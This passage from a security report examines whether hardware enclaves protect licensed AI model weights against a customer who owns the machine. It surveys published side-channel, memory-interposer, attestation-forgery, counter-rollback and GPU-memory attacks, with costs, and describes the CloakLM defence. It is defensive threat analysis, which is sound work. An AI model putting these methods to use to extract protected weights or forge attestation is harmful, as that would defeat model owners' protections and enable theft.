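Even a perfect fingerprint would be the same in the customer's authorised student and an unauthorised second student, because both learned from the same device. If a marked model appears somewhere else, the owner can identify the customer from the fingerprint but can't tell whether the customer trained an extra student or passed on the permitted one. The owner would need a licence that forbids both, or a separate fingerprint for each training run.

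## Does the enclave hold against someone who owns the hardware?

Every design described so far protects a model only while the enclave's secrets stay hidden. Mohanty and colleagues assume that they do in DistilLock, and Zhou and colleagues exclude hardware side channels from their study of obfuscated weights. These limits let researchers examine one problem at a time, but a customer who wants the model can attack whichever part is weakest.

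A customer who read DistilLock's permutations out of the enclave could recover all the teacher model's weights exactly, because the permuted weights are already on the GPU. A thief who defeats either the enclave or the obfuscation gets the model, so the obfuscation is not a second barrier behind the enclave.

### Leaks and faults

Besides timing, a side channel can reveal which parts of memory a program uses. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues exploited such a channel in the version of SGX for ordinary PCs. That version encrypts data on its way to the memory chips but leaves the addresses readable, so someone with physical access can see which locations the enclave uses.

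The memory addresses reveal little about a neural network's weights, because the program usually reads all the weights in the same order for every input. The addresses may reveal the sizes of the layers. A secret permutation is more exposed, because if the enclave copies the third number, then the first, then the second, the addresses reveal that order.

This would be difficult to see from outside the chip. Lee and colleagues point out that a memory request is visible only when the data isn't already in the processor's cache. 4,096 two-byte numbers take up just 8 KB, which can fit in the cache. A careful programmer can also make the enclave access memory in an order that doesn't depend on the secret.

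Other side channels need no hardware tools. *SKYFALL* exploits how AMD processors guess where to find data in the cache, letting someone who controls the machine's system software recover data that a protected virtual machine has left there. XCA's *Mior* (2026), another software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

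In a fault attack, an attacker briefly disturbs the processor, for example through its power supply, so that it skips a check or computes a wrong result. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), fault attacks generally demand more of the attacker than attacks on memory. The same paper presents a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root seed used to derive a chip's attestation keys. Although a chipmaker can often fix flawed software with an update, any seed that has already leaked remains exposed.

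### Intercepting memory traffic

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module, where it can record or alter the traffic. Enclaves on servers encrypt that traffic. A weakness of this encryption is that the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026).

Suppose an enclave writes 3, then 7, then 3 to the same address. Someone watching might see "k9", "f2" and "k9". They can't tell what these stand for at first, but they can tell that the first and third values are equal. If they know from the program's code that it wrote a 3 at a certain moment, they can read "k9" as 3 at that address from then on.

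This method works best on data with few possible values. The usual encryption handles 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight two-byte weights, which have too many possible combinations for an observer to list. A signing key is easier to recover because the signing program repeatedly looks up values from a small table, and which values it looks up reveals the key.

In 2025, two teams used interposers to attack servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap only records traffic, and its researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say they extracted SGX attestation keys. Battering RAM alters traffic so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel (2025) says this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000.

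*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the recording attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine that passed every check as fully up to date. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of the attack that says it takes three minutes and also requires a compromised operating system kernel. A customer who owns the machine already controls the kernel.

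*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can also alter the contents of a DDR5 server's memory. The paper's interposer makes the memory silently discard selected writes, so the processor later reads old data. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date.

| Attack | Affected products | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
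|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers | Up to $1,000 | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on servers, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, protected memory and forged attestation |

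The $159 covers parts for one system when ordered in a batch of ten, but not labour or development. The DDRop team has published its designs and code, so the development is now largely done.

An attack like DDRop could also let a customer exceed a usage limit. Keeping the count in the enclave's own memory stops the customer from restoring an old count from disk, but an interposer could still discard the write that updates the count from 80 to 81. The enclave may then read 80 again and allow one input too many. A discarded write could similarly make the enclave reuse a one-time pad.

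### What the chipmakers guarantee

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but said they do not promise to prevent such attacks. Intel says its server memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and does not protect against that attacker altering data or replacing it with old data. It therefore did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), although that attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 server processors.

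AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave a similar answer about memory aliasing, the technique behind Battering RAM. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm's guarantees for CCA don't cover physical access either.

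These guarantees don't cover an attacker who taps the connections between components, though the Confidential Computing Consortium expects enclaves to withstand one. Tapping those connections is the most obvious attack for a customer who has the machine and wants the model's weights.

Updates can't solve the whole problem. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM, an earlier attack by the Battering RAM team, in software, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved. But the newer attacks exploit the encryption hardware, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to update that hardware in current processors. Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode on recent Xeons against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop could still forge a virtual machine's launch measurement in that mode.

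### The protection that PCs used to have

The PC version of SGX was better protected against these attacks. According to Sakurai, it varied the encryption on every write, so writing the number 3 twice would produce two different codes. It also kept a tree of counters and checks that let the processor detect altered or old data.

That tree took up memory, and the processor needed extra memory accesses to check it. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published in 2021), Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain that they removed the tree from the server version to make large protected memories fast. Their own comparison shows that only the PC version protects against hardware attacks that alter or replay data. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

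The older version of SGX therefore gives a model owner strong physical protection but too little memory for a large model, while the newer version has enough memory but someone with an interposer can attack it. DistilLock needs little protected memory, so it suits the older version. Mohanty and colleagues call SGX readily available on edge processors, but the older version is disappearing. Lee and colleagues date SGX to Intel's sixth-generation processors, and Intel dropped it from consumer chips with the 11th generation, which went on sale in 2020 and 2021. Some of the earlier tests used the Core i7-6700 and i7-8700, which are from the sixth and eighth generations.

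SGX remains available on Intel's server processors, but in the version without the tree. A hospital with an old PC could still run the prototype. A company selling to customers with new laptops would need another enclave:

- Most phones have TrustZone, which doesn't encrypt memory. Phone makers usually decide which programs can run in its Secure world.
- Some Android phones support protected virtual machines, the technology that *ASGARD* extends. These defend against software attacks rather than someone with tools.
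- Laptops have security chips for keys and passwords. Apple's Secure Enclave does similar jobs on its own devices but runs only Apple's code.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday laptops and phones needn't worry about DDRop, because those devices lack the server technology it attacks. Their statement is therefore not evidence that a model would be safe on such devices.

Consumer hardware has its own weaknesses. *Hello Again* (2026) tests the small flash chips that some laptops use to store a counter that should never go backwards. The researchers connected an interposer to the mainboard of a Framework Laptop 13 and attacked this rollback protection to guess Windows login PINs. A flaw in one manufacturer's chips leaked the secret key that protects the counter. A separate flaw in how AMD's system uses such chips made the attack possible even when the chip was sound.

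A usage limit or a stock of one-time pads on a laptop would need the same kind of counter, and the attack shows that a customer could set that counter back to an earlier value, although these laptops weren't protecting AI models.

### One stolen key, many models

Breaking into one enclave exposes only its contents, but a stolen attestation key lets an attacker impersonate an enclave on any computer and request models that were never on the compromised machine.

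When a model owner's key service requests proof, an ordinary program can write a document that identifies the program as the approved enclave and sign it with the stolen key. The program puts its own public key in the document, so it can read the service's reply and decrypt the weights in ordinary memory.

An attacker who obtains a short signing key can trick the model owner into handing over the key to all the weights, without having to recover them one by one from encrypted traffic. The same trick could expose DistilLock's permutations.

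On real systems, Chuang and colleagues could use their stolen key to sign false attestation reports for any program. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, and ran a chat program for a language model without any enclave while passing NVIDIA's checks. A confidential GPU therefore doesn't protect a model if the attestation of the processor next to it is false.

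DDRop can achieve a similar result without stealing a key. The attacker starts a malicious virtual machine and replaces the stored record of what that machine contained at launch. The genuine hardware then signs the false record.

The model's owner can limit the damage by recognising individual machines. Sakurai notes that a stolen key remains linked to the identity of the chip it came from. If the key service accepts only registered chips, a stranger cannot get the model with a key stolen from an unregistered machine. A licensed customer who breaks the enclave on a registered machine still gets the model, and could pass the stolen key to others. The chip maker can revoke the key once someone reports the theft, but an attack on a customer's own premises may never be discovered.

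Attestation can fail even when the keys are safe. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying a proof to an encrypted connection. None of them prevented relay attacks, in which a client checks a genuine enclave but sends its data to a malicious machine. A key service that relies on such a connection could send a model's key to that machine. The temporary public key in the exchange described earlier reduces this risk.

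### Proving where a machine is

Since the hardware can't stop these attacks, the main remedy so far is to check that an attacker can't reach the hardware. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it manages. The verifier checks that the processor in the attestation report matches the one on the certificate, which adds about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar system for its own processors.

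Proof of who manages a machine helps a cloud customer, who can insist on one in a guarded data centre, but it does little for a model owner worried about the device's owner. A hospital could prove that it manages its own server, but the hospital is the party the enclave is supposed to keep out. The model owner would need someone else to guard the machine, perhaps in a locked cabinet on the hospital's premises, and few customers would accept that arrangement for a laptop.

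### Reading a model from a GPU

On a device with an ordinary GPU, an attacker can also look for the weights outside the enclave. The weights travel from the processor to the GPU when the model starts, then stay in the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack called Hermes, which reconstructed neural networks exactly by recording that traffic, without needing any software on the machine. Another attack, TunnelS, copies the GPU's memory while the model is running.

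Jain and colleagues used the TunnelS method to rebuild 16 layers (11 GB) of a Llama model from a copy of the GPU's memory in about eight hours. They could do this because standard software stores each layer in long unbroken stretches of memory, in a predictable order.

DistilLock isn't designed to hide anything on the GPU, so these attacks would reveal only the permuted weights that the customer can already read. The attacks matter more for a design that puts the whole model on a protected GPU. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs encrypt the traffic that Hermes records, but they only block unauthorised reads of the weights in their own memory and don't encrypt them. On an H100, the memory is in the same package as the processor, so tapping it would be much harder than putting a board under a server's memory module.

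Weights inside a processor's enclave aren't automatically safe. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted data.

Jain and colleagues propose a software defence, CloakLM, that scatters the weights across the GPU's memory. It loads the layers in random order and places neighbouring pieces far apart, while the GPU's address tables let the model run as usual. It also sends meaningless traffic to the GPU to slow down anyone copying the memory.

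The tests covered models with 8 to 30 billion weights on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. For Llama 3.1 8B, scattering took 1.58 seconds and reduced the share of memory in unbroken stretches from 91% to 2%. Scattering caused no measurable delay in ordinary use. Afterward, the researchers couldn't rebuild even a 64 MB model in eight hours. In a simulation of Hermes, the accuracy of a stolen two-class classifier fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

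The rebuilding test used a weak attack that tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64 MB model has 32 pieces of 2 MB each, which can be ordered in about 10³⁵ ways. But each piece contains around a million readable weights, at two bytes each. If the model is derived from a public one, an attacker could probably place each piece by comparing it with the public weights. ArrowMatch succeeds against shuffled columns in the same way, and a piece this size is much easier to recognise than a column.

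CloakLM also assumes that the operating system and GPU drivers are trustworthy. Jain and colleagues state that someone who can read the address tables can defeat it, and that they aim to make theft harder, not impossible. CloakLM may help a company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider, but a customer who controls the operating system can look up where every piece of the model is stored.

### Who could carry out these attacks?

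Researchers at KU Leuven list data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways for an attacker to reach a server. A customer with the server on site already has that access and is limited instead by skill, money and the risk of being caught.

| Attacker | Weaknesses within reach |
|---|---|
| Curious customer without special tools | Published software attacks on machines that lack the latest updates |
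| Competitor with a laboratory | Interposers, stolen attestation keys, unencrypted phone memory, counters on laptops |
| State | All of these, plus fault attacks, opened chips, hardware altered before delivery and keys held by chipmakers |

The first group is the largest and the easiest to stop. Most customers won't attack an enclave, and updates will stop many of those who download an attack program. With DistilLock, though, a curious customer can save the permuted embeddings without breaking the enclave.

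The second group now needs little laboratory equipment. For a company that wants a rival's model, $1,000 of equipment and a few months of an engineer's time cost far less than training a similar one. The published attacks still require a suitable server and considerable knowledge of its memory system, and a failed attempt might damage the server. The need for secrecy is probably a stronger deterrent than the expense, because a company that used the stolen model openly could face legal action.

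A state could attack the supply chain as well as the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention planting interposers in servers during delivery and using legal powers to gain access. A state could also target the attestation keys. According to Johnson and colleagues, Intel builds a root key into each SGX processor for attestation and keeps a copy, which it uses to issue the processor's certificate. A state that obtained those copies could impersonate genuine machines without physical access to them.
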